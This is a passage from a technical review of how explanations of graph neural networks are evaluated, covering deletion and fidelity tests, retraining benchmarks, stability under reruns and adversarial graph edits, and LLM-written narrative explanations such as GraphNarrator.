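Explanation methods also remove edges while they compute their scores. Integrated gradients can scale all the edges up from 0 to 1, and a program can apply this scaling before or after it computes the message weights. Di Mauro and colleagues used both variants to rank the edges of the same graphs, then tested each ranking with both kinds of removal. They removed the top 10 to 50 percent of edges in steps and measured the area under the curve of the drop in the class score. Each row of the table averages 40 trained models.

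| Graphs and model | Lead of the "deletion" ranking when edges are deleted | Lead of the "message" ranking when messages are suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

In the first three rows, each ranking has the larger average under the test that matches how it was built. This happened in nine of the eleven combinations of dataset and model where the two tests could give different results. In the other two, shown in the last rows of the table, the "message" ranking had the larger average under both tests. For the nine GIN models, the two kinds of removal gave the same results up to rounding errors, as the theory predicts.

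A benchmark can therefore favour a method merely because both remove edges in the same way. The experiment compared two variants of integrated gradients, so it does not show how often a published ranking of different methods would change. An exploratory test with GNNExplainer had weaker results. The same ranking of edges scored differently under the two kinds of removal in seven of eleven combinations, but each variant won the test that matched its own kind of removal in only four, and repeated runs on the same graph often gave different results.

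The result also depends on which output the test measures. On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's ranking did better under message suppression when the researchers measured the class score, and better under deletion when they measured the probability. Researchers also have to choose whether to remove one or both directions of a two-way link, because a GNN treats the link as two separate edges and removing one can leave the other active. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting all these choices, and trying both deletion and suppression when the question doesn't settle which is right. Deletion is the natural test of whether a citation mattered, while suppression is better for testing whether the content sent along it mattered.

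### Deletion tests of gradient methods

Llorente and colleagues used deletion to test how well methods rank the neighbours of a paper. They deleted neighbours in steps of 10 percent, first from most to least important, then in reverse order. After each step, they recorded how many papers kept the model's original label and how much the probability of that label had changed. Because they compared with the original label instead of the true one, the test also covered the model's mistakes.

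The table shows the areas under the resulting curves for a two-layer GCN with self-loops on Cora. If a ranking is good, removing the top-ranked neighbours first should change many predictions, and removing the bottom-ranked ones first should change few.

| Method | Labels kept, top first (lower is better) | Labels kept, bottom first (higher is better) | Probability change, top first (higher is better) | Probability change, bottom first (lower is better) |
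|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| PGExplainer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Plain gradient's ranking of neighbours clearly contains information, since deleting the top-ranked neighbours first changed far more labels than deleting the bottom-ranked ones first. With PGExplainer's ranking, the order of deletion made almost no difference.

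Llorente and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer is better at finding neighbours that can change the label, and that gradient methods are better at measuring importance in general. Their figures only partly support the second conclusion. In all six combinations of dataset and model with self-loops, GNNExplainer matched or slightly beat plain gradient at finding the neighbours that changed the probability most. Gradient methods did better only at finding the neighbours that changed it least.

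Plain gradient's good result also doesn't show that it detects relevant text. In a nearly linear GNN, it ranks nodes mostly by their position in the graph, and deleting a neighbour tends to change the output more the larger its weight in the average. A ranking by position alone might have done about as well, but the study did not test one.

In Cora, 73 percent of the papers kept their label even when every neighbour was deleted, because the model could rely on the paper's own text. For such a paper, a test that counts changed labels can't show that a highlighted neighbour mattered, even if that neighbour affected the probability.

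### Graphs the model has never seen

Deletion can produce graphs unlike the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, where the model predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. The standard explanation is a nitro group, which has only two edges, and a model trained on whole molecules may make an arbitrary prediction for such a small fragment.

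Suppose a model adds 2 points for a complete nitro group and 0.1 for every atom, subtracts 3, and predicts "mutagenic" if the score is positive. If all the training molecules have about 18 atoms, the atoms always add about 1.8 points, so each prediction depends on whether the nitro group is present. A molecule with the group scores about 2 + 1.8 − 3 = 0.8, and one without it scores about −1.2.

Keeping only the three atoms of the nitro group gives 2 + 0.3 − 3 = −0.7, so the correct explanation fails the sufficiency test. Removing nine unrelated carbon atoms gives 2 + 0.9 − 3 = −0.1, so a highlight on those atoms passes the necessity test. This kind of error also occurs in practice. Zheng and colleagues found in *F-Fidelity* that ordinary fidelity sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

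The fragment scores are still real outputs of the model, so they are reliable evidence of how it treats fragments. But most users want to know why the model classified a normal molecule as it did, and its behaviour on fragments can be a poor guide to that.

Masking can cause a similar problem even when no edge is deleted outright. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, note that multiplying a message by a number below 1 weakens its content and also makes it smaller. They masked graphs according to the known correct explanation, and the messages still shrank below their normal size, with a gap that grew from layer to layer. A drop in the output may then come from the reduced size instead of the lost content. Their alternative mixes the message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

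$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the message that survives. The average squared length stays the same for every $\rho$, because the random directions cancel out on average. This removes one source of error, but a random vector would not have appeared as a message in training either.

### Deleting less at a time

Robust fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, removes only a random share $\alpha$ of the highlighted edges, repeats this many times and averages the results:

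$$\text{RFid}_+ = f(G) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(G \setminus H_\alpha)\big]$$

$H_\alpha$ is the randomly chosen part of the highlight. The matching version of $\text{Fid}_-$ removes a randomly chosen part of the graph outside the highlight. The altered graphs stay closer to real ones, and the researchers report better agreement with known explanations than with ordinary fidelity.

The method distinguishes the correct highlight from the arbitrary one on the invented molecule if it removes atoms and $\alpha$ is one third. Removing three of the nine carbon atoms leaves a score of 0.5, so the label stays the same and the arbitrary highlight fails. Removing one of the three atoms in the nitro group destroys the group and gives a score of −1.3, which changes the label, so the correct highlight passes.

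However, partial deletion can give a correct highlight a robust score of zero when the evidence is redundant. In the model where either mention is enough, removing P and Q together lowers the output by 1, but removing half of the highlight leaves one of them in place, so the output doesn't change. Users have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing how much redundancy there is.

*F-Fidelity* extends this approach. Zheng and colleagues point out that some models react badly even to small deletions, and that a fixed share of a large explanation is still a large deletion. They therefore first train the model a little further on inputs with randomly missing parts, and then cap the total amount removed. To check the new score, they damaged an explanation method's output in steps, so they knew how the versions should rank. On images, time series and text, the new score recovered this order better than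 earlier scores.

The extra training makes the model more reliable on incomplete inputs, but it also changes the model. If the original relied only on P and the adjusted version has learned to use Q when P is missing, deleting P will make it look less important than it was to the original, even though the highlight on P was faithful.

### Training again on the highlights

A more radical fix is to train a new network on the altered data. Hooker and others introduced this for images and called it ROAR. They removed the pixels that an explanation method marked as important, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. Zheng and colleagues describe this test as weak because the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the class. If a method always highlights two nodes in one class and five in the other, a new network can learn to tell the classes apart by the number of missing nodes.

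Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, extended retraining to graphs. They trained one network on only the edges that a method ranked highest and another on only the edges it ranked lowest, then tested both on complete graphs. The method has found useful edges if the first network does well, but it has missed some if the second does well.

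If a network trained on graphs with some edges removed succeeds on complete test graphs, the remaining edges must have contained enough information to learn the task. Failure doesn't show that they lacked this information, because a network can fail for many reasons, including bad luck in training or the difference between the training and test graphs.

They also found that leftover nodes can distort the test. After most edges are deleted, many nodes have no links, but a network can still learn from their features. Removing these isolated nodes lowered accuracy from 65 to 17 percent on one dataset and from 85 to 65 percent on another. The paper reports the first drop for MUTAG and the second for ENZYME, but the names are probably swapped, since 17 percent is what guessing would give for the six classes of ENZYME and is far worse than guessing for the two classes of MUTAG.

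GNNExplainer did about as well as a random ranking in most experiments. The other results depended heavily on the set-up. For graphs containing either a five-node ring or a "house", PGExplainer found both patterns in a GCN but only one in a GIN. Grad-CAM missed the house in the GCN and found both patterns in the GIN. When the researchers added a third class with triangles, PGExplainer did no better than random on the GCN. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that retraining cannot serve as a general benchmark, and recommend it only for comparing methods on one chosen network, dataset and explanation size.

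More fundamentally, retraining measures what a new network can learn, which may differ from what the original network used. As with planted patterns, the original may rely on P and ignore an equally informative Q. A new network trained on the low-ranked parts can then learn the task from Q, so a method that faithfully ranked Q low gets a worse score. In one experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, a GCN learned much more from highlights made for a GIN than a new GIN did. The highlights contained information that the GIN, the architecture they were supposed to explain, could not use as well.

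In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) train a new network on the complete graphs, but penalise it if its output is sensitive to nodes outside the explanation. They then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, for instance in molecular weight. They expect a network guided to the true causes to cope better with these unfamiliar graphs. The score is the relative gain in accuracy over a network trained without the penalty, so a rise from 70 to 77 percent would score 10.

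For graph attention networks, known correct explanations produced gains of 0.01 to 10.6 percent in the main comparison. On MUTAG, most explanation methods produced smaller gains, and the input times gradient method made the network worse on two of the four splits by molecular weight. On artificial graphs with triangles, many methods scored exactly zero, largely because the procedure reduces each method's output to one typical connected pattern. That pattern was often a chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and none were left to penalise.

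The gains may also be overstated, because Zhang and colleagues report the best result on the other splits instead of the average. The test is meant to find causes in the data. If a trained GNN relies on a coincidence, such as a solvent that is common among toxic molecules, a faithful explanation will highlight that coincidence and should do badly on this test.

### Deleting a word

Words are deleted either before or inside the text encoder, and the choice can matter even more than it does for nodes. Zheng and colleagues say the usual options are to replace a token with a placeholder or with a vector of zeros.

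The earlier example of the post "not true" shows how far the results can differ. The encoder weights "not" by three quarters and "true" by one quarter, the inputs are −2 and 1, and the score for "true rumour" is −1.25. There are at least three ways to remove "not":

| What the program removes | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself, before encoding | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Its input vector, replaced with zeros | 0.25 | 1.50 |
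| Its output vector, just before pooling | −1.25 | 0 |

In the first case, "true" is the only word left, so it gets all the weight, because attention weights add up to 1. In the second, "not" keeps its three quarters of the weight but contributes nothing. CT-LRP's filter removes a token in the third way, and "not" again appears to have no effect. In a graph, the first case corresponds to deleting an edge and the second to suppressing its message.

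Replacing a word with a placeholder can hide its importance. BERT was trained partly to predict the words behind placeholders, so if a program hides "learning" in "reinforcement learning", BERT may largely reconstruct the word from its neighbour. The output would then barely change even if the model relies on the word. Deleting many words at once can instead exaggerate their importance, because the remaining fragments may produce a text vector unlike any the GNN was trained on.

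Words also repeat across papers in a citation graph. If P, Q and T all contain "reinforcement", deleting it from P alone may have no effect, just as deleting one paper may have no effect when either of two is enough. Deleting the word from all three tests whether the prediction depends on it at all, but doesn't show whether the highlight in P was right.

### What a good score supports

If a method has a high $\text{Fid}_+$ and a $\text{Fid}_-$ near zero for small highlights, a reader can believe that, under the kind of removal the researchers used, the highlighted parts together usually had a large effect on this model's output and were usually enough to preserve it.

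Perfect scores don't show that every highlighted node mattered. In the model that requires both P and Q, adding an irrelevant paper to the highlight leaves both scores perfect. *QGShap* notes that fidelity can stay high even when a method gives the largest scores to the wrong nodes, and Di Mauro and colleagues cite work by Azzolin and others, who constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model. Removing the whole highlight at once also leaves the order of the shades largely untested, because the darkest and palest words disappear together.

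The same average can also come from very different cases. A mean $\text{Fid}_+$ of 0.6 could come from a drop of 0.6 in every graph, or from a drop of 1 in 60 percent of the graphs and no change in the rest. A reader looking at one highlighted graph can't tell which kind it is. Two extra runs of the model would give the scores for that graph, and a program could print them beside the picture, along with the size of the highlight and the method of removal.

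## How much do highlights change when the graph, the training run or the method changes?

A deletion score describes one highlighted map, but the map for the same prediction could often have been different if the program had started from other random numbers, the developers had retrained the model, T had cited one more paper, or someone had chosen another explanation method. The meaning of a changed map depends on which of these happened.

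| What changes | Methods whose maps can change | Possible reasons for a different map |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the program just runs again | Methods that use random numbers, such as GNNExplainer and SmoothGrad | Randomness in the method |
| The model, after new training | Nearly all | The new model relies on other evidence, or computes the same answers differently |
| A few links or features | Nearly all | The model relies on other evidence in the edited graph, or the method overreacts |
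| The explanation method | All | The methods measure different things, or at least one of them is wrong |

### Running the same method again

Plain gradient, input times gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and LRP use no random numbers, so on a fixed model and graph each gives the same map every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. SmoothGrad adds random noise, and GNNExplainer usually starts its search from a random mask, so their maps can vary between runs. PGExplainer repeats its maps once trained, but training it again can produce different ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists identical explanations for identical inputs among its quality criteria.

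Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested this as part of a benchmark with about two million explanations. They ran each method repeatedly on the same input, scaled every map $s$ to length 1 and scored each pair of maps by

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat s_1 - \hat s_2 \rVert_2$$

They call the average of these scores stability, although it doesn't measure the effect of edits to the graph. The ranges below cover their averages for four kinds of task, in which GNNs predicted either a class or a number for either a node or an edge.

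| Method | Stability of feature scores | Stability of edge scores | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, input times gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.3–1.3 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.9–2.7 |
| GraphMask | 0.96–0.97 | 0.80–0.89 | 3.4–12.4 |

GNNExplainer's scores are less reassuring than they look, because unrelated maps can score well above 0 on this scale. Two maps with no negative scores and no overlap would get 0.29. Two unrelated masks with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would get about 0.65, although the guidelines by Nerini and colleagues describe a score of 0 as "completely random".

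A stability score of 0.97 is also possible when the darkest edges change from run to run. Suppose GNNExplainer gives every edge a value near 0.5, with random variation of about 4 percent that differs between runs. The score is then 0.97, but the darkest quarter of the edges is random each time, so a display that highlights only that quarter would look very different after each run.

The guidelines are inconsistent about how high the score should be. They call 0.95 or more suitable for reports to regulators, but warn that GNNExplainer's 0.96 to 0.97 may be a problem in such reports. Their advice to run such methods several times is sound, but following it is slow. Ten runs of GNNExplainer would take 9 to 27 seconds per prediction at the speeds above, and would give 45 pairs of maps to compare.

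A score of 1.00 means only that the method gives the same result each time. In the saturated model, plain gradient gives both papers a misleading zero in every run.

### Training the model again

Suppose P and Q each reveal T's subject throughout the training data. Two training runs may produce one GNN that relies on P and another that relies on Q. Faithful maps of these GNNs must differ, so the difference isn't a fault in the explanation method. But it matters to readers who want to learn about the papers' subject rather than about one GNN, because P's box may be dark only by chance in training.

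Redundancy of this general kind also affects GNNs that produce their own explanations. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) blame it for the inconsistent explanations these models give when trained with different random seeds.

A saliency map that never changes after retraining is also suspicious. In a linear GNN, plain gradient ranks the nodes in the same order after every training run, and even with random weights, because the ranking doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

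Saliency maps can differ even between models that make the same predictions on every real input, as happened with the two hand-built WOMBAT networks for the same group of atoms.

### How one extra citation can empty a map

Some methods react violently to a tiny edit. Suppose each paper that T cites adds some evidence for reinforcement learning, and the model caps the total $s$ at 1:

$$y = \min(1, s)$$

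P contributes 0.5 and Q contributes 0.49, so $s = 0.99$, just below the cap of 1. A slight increase in either contribution raises the output by the same amount, so both papers have a gradient of 1. If T also cites a paper V that contributes 0.02, the total rises to 1.01. The output changes only from 0.99 to 1, but all the gradients are now 0 because slight changes in the contributions no longer affect it.

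| Method | Scores of P and Q before the edit | Scores of P and Q after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0.50 and 0.49 | 0 and 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 per paper | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.48 and 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.50 and 0.49 | 0.50 and 0.49 |

Integrated gradients hardly change because nearly all of the line from the baseline to the input is still below the cap. SmoothGrad averages over inputs on both sides of the cap, but with 50 random samples its scores would typically be off by about 0.07, so running it again could change the map more than the new citation does.

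*Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) derives an upper limit on how much the plain gradient can change when a node's features change. The limit is the size of the feature change multiplied by a factor that depends on the model's weights and on how much its prediction changes. Such a limit cannot hold at a cap, where the output stops rising and the gradient falls from 1 to 0 however small the step. GNNs with ReLUs have many points where the gradient jumps like this. The paper reports that its measurements agree with its theory, but averages over many small edits can easily miss a jump that happens only at particular inputs.

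### Small random edits

Agarwal and colleagues also measured stability on real graphs. They slightly changed a node's features or randomly rewired some of its edges, then explained the prediction again. Each explanation kept the top quarter of the features or edges, and the instability score is a normalised distance between the old and new selections. The table shows results for a graph of credit customers and for ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph.

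| Method | Instability, credit graph | Instability, citation graph |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.426 | 0.375 |
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.378 |
| Plain gradient | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.140 | 0.372 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.381 |
| GraphMask | 0.036 | 0.125 |

Two random selections of a quarter of the edges differ, on average, on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent, of all edges. GNNExplainer's scores are almost exactly 0.375 on both graphs, so its top quarter changed about as much as a random selection would. This is consistent with its high scores in repeated runs if most of its mask values are close together. The test cannot separate the effect of the edits from that of GNNExplainer's random starts. Plain gradient and integrated gradients have no random starts, so their changes come from the edits alone. On the citation graph,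 they were nearly as unstable as random masks.

GraphMask was by far the most stable method, although it was the least repeatable in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues. One possible reason is that Agarwal and colleagues trained its network once and used it for both the original and the edited graph. On the citation graph, GraphMask was stable but not faithful. When Agarwal and colleagues kept only the parts it selected, the predictions moved further from the originals than with any other method, including random masks. These results also come from a single GNN architecture, as Longa and colleagues point out.

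### Searching for edits that mislead

Random edits may miss the worst cases, so two groups searched for edits that change the explanation as much as possible but preserve the predicted label. According to *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), researchers had already found such changes for image and text networks but had paid little attention to graphs.

The other group, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, limited themselves to two added or removed links per graph. They did not allow deleting a highlighted link, since that would trivially change the highlight, and they required the edited graph to keep a similar distribution of links per node. They explained correct predictions of a graph convolutional network and measured the share of originally highlighted links that were missing from the new highlight.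 In each cell, the first figure is for random edits and the second is for the more effective of their two search methods.

| Method | OGBN-Products (nodes in a product network) | MUTAG (molecules) | REDDIT-Binary (online discussions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 21% / 42% | 35% / 65% | 33% / 48% |
| PGExplainer | 8% / 36% | 45% / 65% | 30% / 43% |
| GSAT, which learns random masks | 12% / 32% | 26% / 70% | 27% / 57% |
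| Plain gradient | 19% / 42% | 18% / 54% | 13% / 55% |

The researchers designed the edits against GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT. They tested plain gradient only with edits made for methods like these, and it did no better. Plain gradient gives the same result every time it runs on the same model and graph, so random starts cannot explain its changes. An attack built specifically for gradients might do even more damage, but these figures don't show how much. The comparison also leaves out integrated gradients, the method that performed best under the cap.

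Some of the change in GNNExplainer's highlights could come from rerunning it, and the results table has no row for reruns without edits. The gap between random and chosen edits is therefore better evidence than the totals. The molecules typically have only about 20 bonds, so two edits change a tenth of the molecule and may produce one that could not exist. The results for the much larger product network are more relevant to citation graphs. On MUTAG and REDDIT-Binary, shorter highlights were easier to disrupt than longer ones.

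Li, Pang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a GNN correctly flags a social network account as malicious. The account's owner has linked it to some normal users. If the explanation highlights those links instead of the ones to other malicious accounts, a moderator may suspect the wrong people.

Li, Wang and colleagues built GXAttack to attack PGExplainer. They chose this explainer partly because a 2023 benchmark had found it the most stable method, although it had done no better than random masks on the citation graph above. The attack had full access to the model and the explainer. They tested it on seven sets of artificial graphs with a known pattern and scored each highlight by its overlap with that pattern, meaning the number of edges in both divided by the number in either.

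GXAttack changed an average of 3.3 to 7.0 edges per prediction, which lowered PGExplainer's overlap by 0.09 to 0.27 but changed at most 0.2 percent of the labels. Flipping 15 random edges had almost no effect on the overlap. Randomly rewiring 16 edges near the node lowered the overlap far more, but also changed 16 to 27 percent of the labels.

Their results also depend on how stability is measured. On the second set of graphs, the damaging edits cut PGExplainer's overlap from 0.64 to 0.38, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new maps, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.975. Random flips left the overlap unchanged but gave a lower cosine similarity, 0.945. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the damaging edits would seem milder than the random flips.

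The edits made for PGExplainer also affected some other methods. These are the overlaps from one run on the same set of graphs:

| Method | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| SubgraphX | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random highlights | 0.17 | 0.10 |

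Among the gradient-based methods, only Grad-CAM found the pattern before the edits. Plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did worse than random highlights here, so the edits could hardly make their highlights worse. Li, Wang and colleagues say that testing the attack on these three methods may not be meaningful.

The random highlights also lost over 40 percent of their overlap, about the same share as GNNExplainer and Grad-CAM. Random highlighting ignores the model, so the edits must have made the pattern harder to hit. GXAttack may delete edges of the pattern, and no method can highlight a deleted edge. Some of the fall in the other rows probably has the same cause. On two other sets of graphs in the same run, PGExplainer lost a clearly larger share than random highlights did, so the attack still seems to have had some effect beyond making the pattern harder to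 hit.

### When the explanation ought to change

Defenders of these methods can argue that an explanation should change if the model reaches the same answer in a different way. The first example with four papers supports them. P contributed 0.30 to the lead of reinforcement learning and Q contributed 0.13, so a display of the two strongest citations highlights P and Q. If T also cites a paper V with the vector (0.9, 0.0), the average includes four papers. P and V now contribute 0.225 each, and Q contributes only 0.10. The label stays the same, but a faithful display now highlights P and V. By the measure in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, half of the original highlight has disappeared, although the method made no mistake.

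An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the computation is unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues only hypothesise that small edits which preserve the prediction also preserve the essence of what the model does. In their experiments, these edits moved the probability of the predicted class by 9 to 16 percentage points on average, while random flips moved it by 0.3 to 5 points. The computation had clearly changed in some way, though the main evidence behind the prediction may not have.

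The reply does not justify changes between runs of the explanation method on the same model and graph, because the model's computation is identical. For edited graphs, a deletion test can help to decide whether the highlight should have changed. If deleting the originally highlighted part from the edited graph still lowers the output as much as before, that part still matters, and a method that stopped highlighting it has missed something. In a network built by hand to follow a known rule, researchers could instead edit parts of the graph that the rule ignores.

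The capped model is harder to judge. A slight change in P affected the output before V was added, but not afterwards. Plain gradient showed this correctly, so its sudden change is faithful as a measure of sensitivity. It is wrong as an account of what produced the score, because P and Q still supplied nearly all of it.

### Two methods, one prediction

Changing the method can alter a saliency map more than any edit to the graph. It can reverse the sign of a word's score, as it did for "true" in the post "not true". In Higgins and colleagues' small gene networks with a single decisive node, the darkest node differed between plain gradient and integrated gradients in 6 of the 20 test graphs, although both methods explained the same predictions of the same GNN.

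The overlaps from *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* imply an even larger disagreement. Before the edits, GNNExplainer had an average overlap of 0.71 with the pattern, so on average at least 71 percent of its highlighted edges were in the pattern. Plain gradient highlighted almost none of the pattern's edges, so on average it could have highlighted at most about 29 percent of the edges that GNNExplainer did. Plain gradient's overlap of zero is so extreme that it may partly come from how the program turned node scores into edge scores.

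Two maps can disagree and both be correct. After V arrives in the capped model, plain gradient gives P a sensitivity of 0 and integrated gradients give it a contribution of 0.50, and both scores are right. But if a display labels both scores "importance", readers can't tell that they measure different things, and someone who can choose between methods can pick the map that supports the conclusion they want.

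Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures* that combining several maps to make explanations more stable can produce contradictory results when the inputs or models differ. They also reject retraining the model to make its explanations more robust, because that produces a different model from the one users wanted to understand. Combining maps has a further problem, because the average of a sensitivity and a contribution measures neither.

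### Adding a confidence score to the map

A program could show readers how far to trust each highlight, but the model's confidence in its prediction is a poor measure of this. In experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, PGExplainer's highlights tended to be less accurate for predictions with a probability of at least 90 percent than for less certain ones. The highlights were about as accurate for incorrect predictions as for correct ones.

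If a method starts randomly, the program could run it many times and print how often each edge is highlighted. This would have shown that near-equal edges were being reshuffled in the GNNExplainer example. But the percentages can mislead. In the saturated model, GNNExplainer might highlight P in half of the runs and Q in the other half. The 50 percent for each would look like doubt about whether they matter, even though either one is enough on its own. Plain gradient has no random start, so everything it highlights would get 100 percent, whether or not the map is right.

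*Is Your Explanation Reliable* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a confidence score into the explanation method. The method, ConfExplainer, starts from the graph information bottleneck, a principle for finding the smallest part of a graph that still carries the information behind the prediction. It adds a confidence constraint to estimate how reliable each explanation is. Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned with graphs unlike the training data, where explanations may fail without any visible sign. They report that the score makes explanations more trustworthy and robust.

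A learned confidence score needs its own test. If a program prints "90 percent" beside many highlighted links, about nine in ten of those links should matter by some independent check, such as a hand-built rule or a deletion test. The score is also limited by the goal it was trained on. If an explainer looks for a part of the graph that is sufficient for the prediction, a high score may be justified, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that the prediction would fail without that part.

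## Do written explanations or self-explaining models mislead less?

Adding a confidence score to every highlight would clutter an already crowded display. Pan and colleagues argue that highlighted words are the wrong format for linked texts because a prediction can depend on many papers at once. Scoring every word then produces a lot of repetition. In the paper's own Cora display, for example, the phrase "reinforcement learning" appears in six of the thirteen papers. Readers also have to combine the words into an explanation themselves. Pan and colleagues' system, GraphNarrator, writes a short text instead. Other researchers have kept the highlights but changed the GNN so that it first selects part of the graph and then classifies only that part.

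### From token scores to sentences

GraphNarrator starts from the same token scores as a heat map. A program turns the scored graph into a structured document. The paper whose label needs explaining comes first, the papers linked to it follow as sections, and papers further away become subsections. The program drops any paper without a high-scoring word and adds cross-references for links between papers in different sections. It puts each word's score in brackets after the word, as in "reward(6.03)".

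A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives this document together with the predicted label and one worked example, and drafts an explanation. Pan and colleagues score each draft $E$ in three ways:

$$f_S = \log \frac{P(R \mid G_M, E)}{P(R \mid G_M)}, \qquad f_F = \log \frac{P(\hat y \mid E)}{P(\hat y)}, \qquad f_B = \frac{|E|}{|G|}$$

$R$ stands for the words with the highest token scores, $G_M$ for the graph's text with those words hidden, and $\hat y$ for the predicted label. $f_S$ is high if the draft makes the hidden words easier to guess, and $f_F$ is high if it makes the label easier to guess. Another language model estimates the probabilities of the hidden words and the label. $f_B$ is the length of the draft relative to the graph's text and should be low.

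In each round, Pan and colleagues select 50 drafts that score in the better half on all three measures and train the drafting model further on them. They then train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the best explanations. Users would run this smaller model, which receives the graph's text and the predicted label but no token scores.

### High scores for naming the label

Pan and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Simulatability is the share of cases in which the explanation is enough to infer the GNN's prediction. PMI-10% is their name for $f_S$ for the top tenth of the words. The table compares GraphNarrator with GPT-4o and with SMV, an earlier method that describes saliency maps in words and also ran on GPT-4o. DBLP is another citation network, and the books come from the co-purchase network.

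| Method | Simulatability: Cora | DBLP | Books | PMI-10%: Cora | DBLP | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without token scores | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.414 | 0.142 | 0.456 |
| SMV, with token scores | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.359 | 0.139 | 0.441 |
| GraphNarrator | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.418 | 0.155 | 0.533 |

GraphNarrator leads in every column, but on Cora it barely beats GPT-4o, which was given only the text and the label. SMV used token scores but did worse than GPT-4o in all six columns. SMV and GPT-4o differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that token scores are harmful.

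A more direct comparison suggests that the saliency scores add little. When Pan and colleagues removed the saliency input from GraphNarrator on Cora, simulatability stayed at 0.97 and PMI-10% fell only from 0.418 to 0.402. If the PMI values are natural logarithms, the explanations made the hidden words 1.52 times as likely with the saliency input and 1.49 times as likely without it. The selection step may still have used token scores in the version without this input, so the scores could matter more than the comparison suggests.

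Both measures give higher scores to any text on the right topic. An explanation that mentions rewards and agents makes such words easier to guess in almost any paper on reinforcement learning, regardless of which words the GNN relied on. The hidden words also come from a saliency method, so a high PMI-10% shows that the explanation agrees with that method, even where the method is wrong.

It is even easier for an unfaithful explanation to score well on simulatability. The text for the Cora paper opens by saying that it will explain the classification into "Reinforcement Learning", so the reader can predict the model's output by copying that label. The sentence "The model predicted reinforcement learning" would get a perfect score without explaining anything. Pan and colleagues hid label-related words when they computed $f_F$ for training, but they describe no such step for the final test.

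Hiding the label would not be enough, because readers can infer the class from a text that argues for it. In the first four-paper example, a text about T's robot learning by trial and error would make the label easy to infer, although the answer depends on the citation of P, not on T's own text. Asking readers to predict what happens on edited graphs would expose the mistake.

An example in GraphNarrator shows how a fluent text can hide a fault in the GNN. The GNN put a book about Cambodia in the category "Europe", although "Asia" was available. Pan and colleagues asked the language model to justify this classification. The explanation treats the words "english" and "french" as signs of a European context, connects the destruction of Cambodia in the Nixon and Kissinger years with European interests, and concludes that key terms support the label. A heat map with "french" in dark red might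 have made the reader suspicious.

### Which explanations do people prefer?

Pan and colleagues also asked three annotators to rate explanations from 1 to 7. GraphNarrator had the highest average in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was insight into the decision process on Cora, where SMV scored 5.2 and GraphNarrator 4.6. All three methods wrote text, so the ratings don't test the argument that text is better than highlighted words.

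Two other studies did compare text with a graph display. *GraphXAIN* used GPT-4o to write narratives from GNNExplainer's output for two GNNs, one predicting whether a basketball player had a high salary and the other predicting film ratings. Twenty machine learning researchers and practitioners rated the original graph and feature scores, the narrative alone, and both together by scoring their agreement with eight statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

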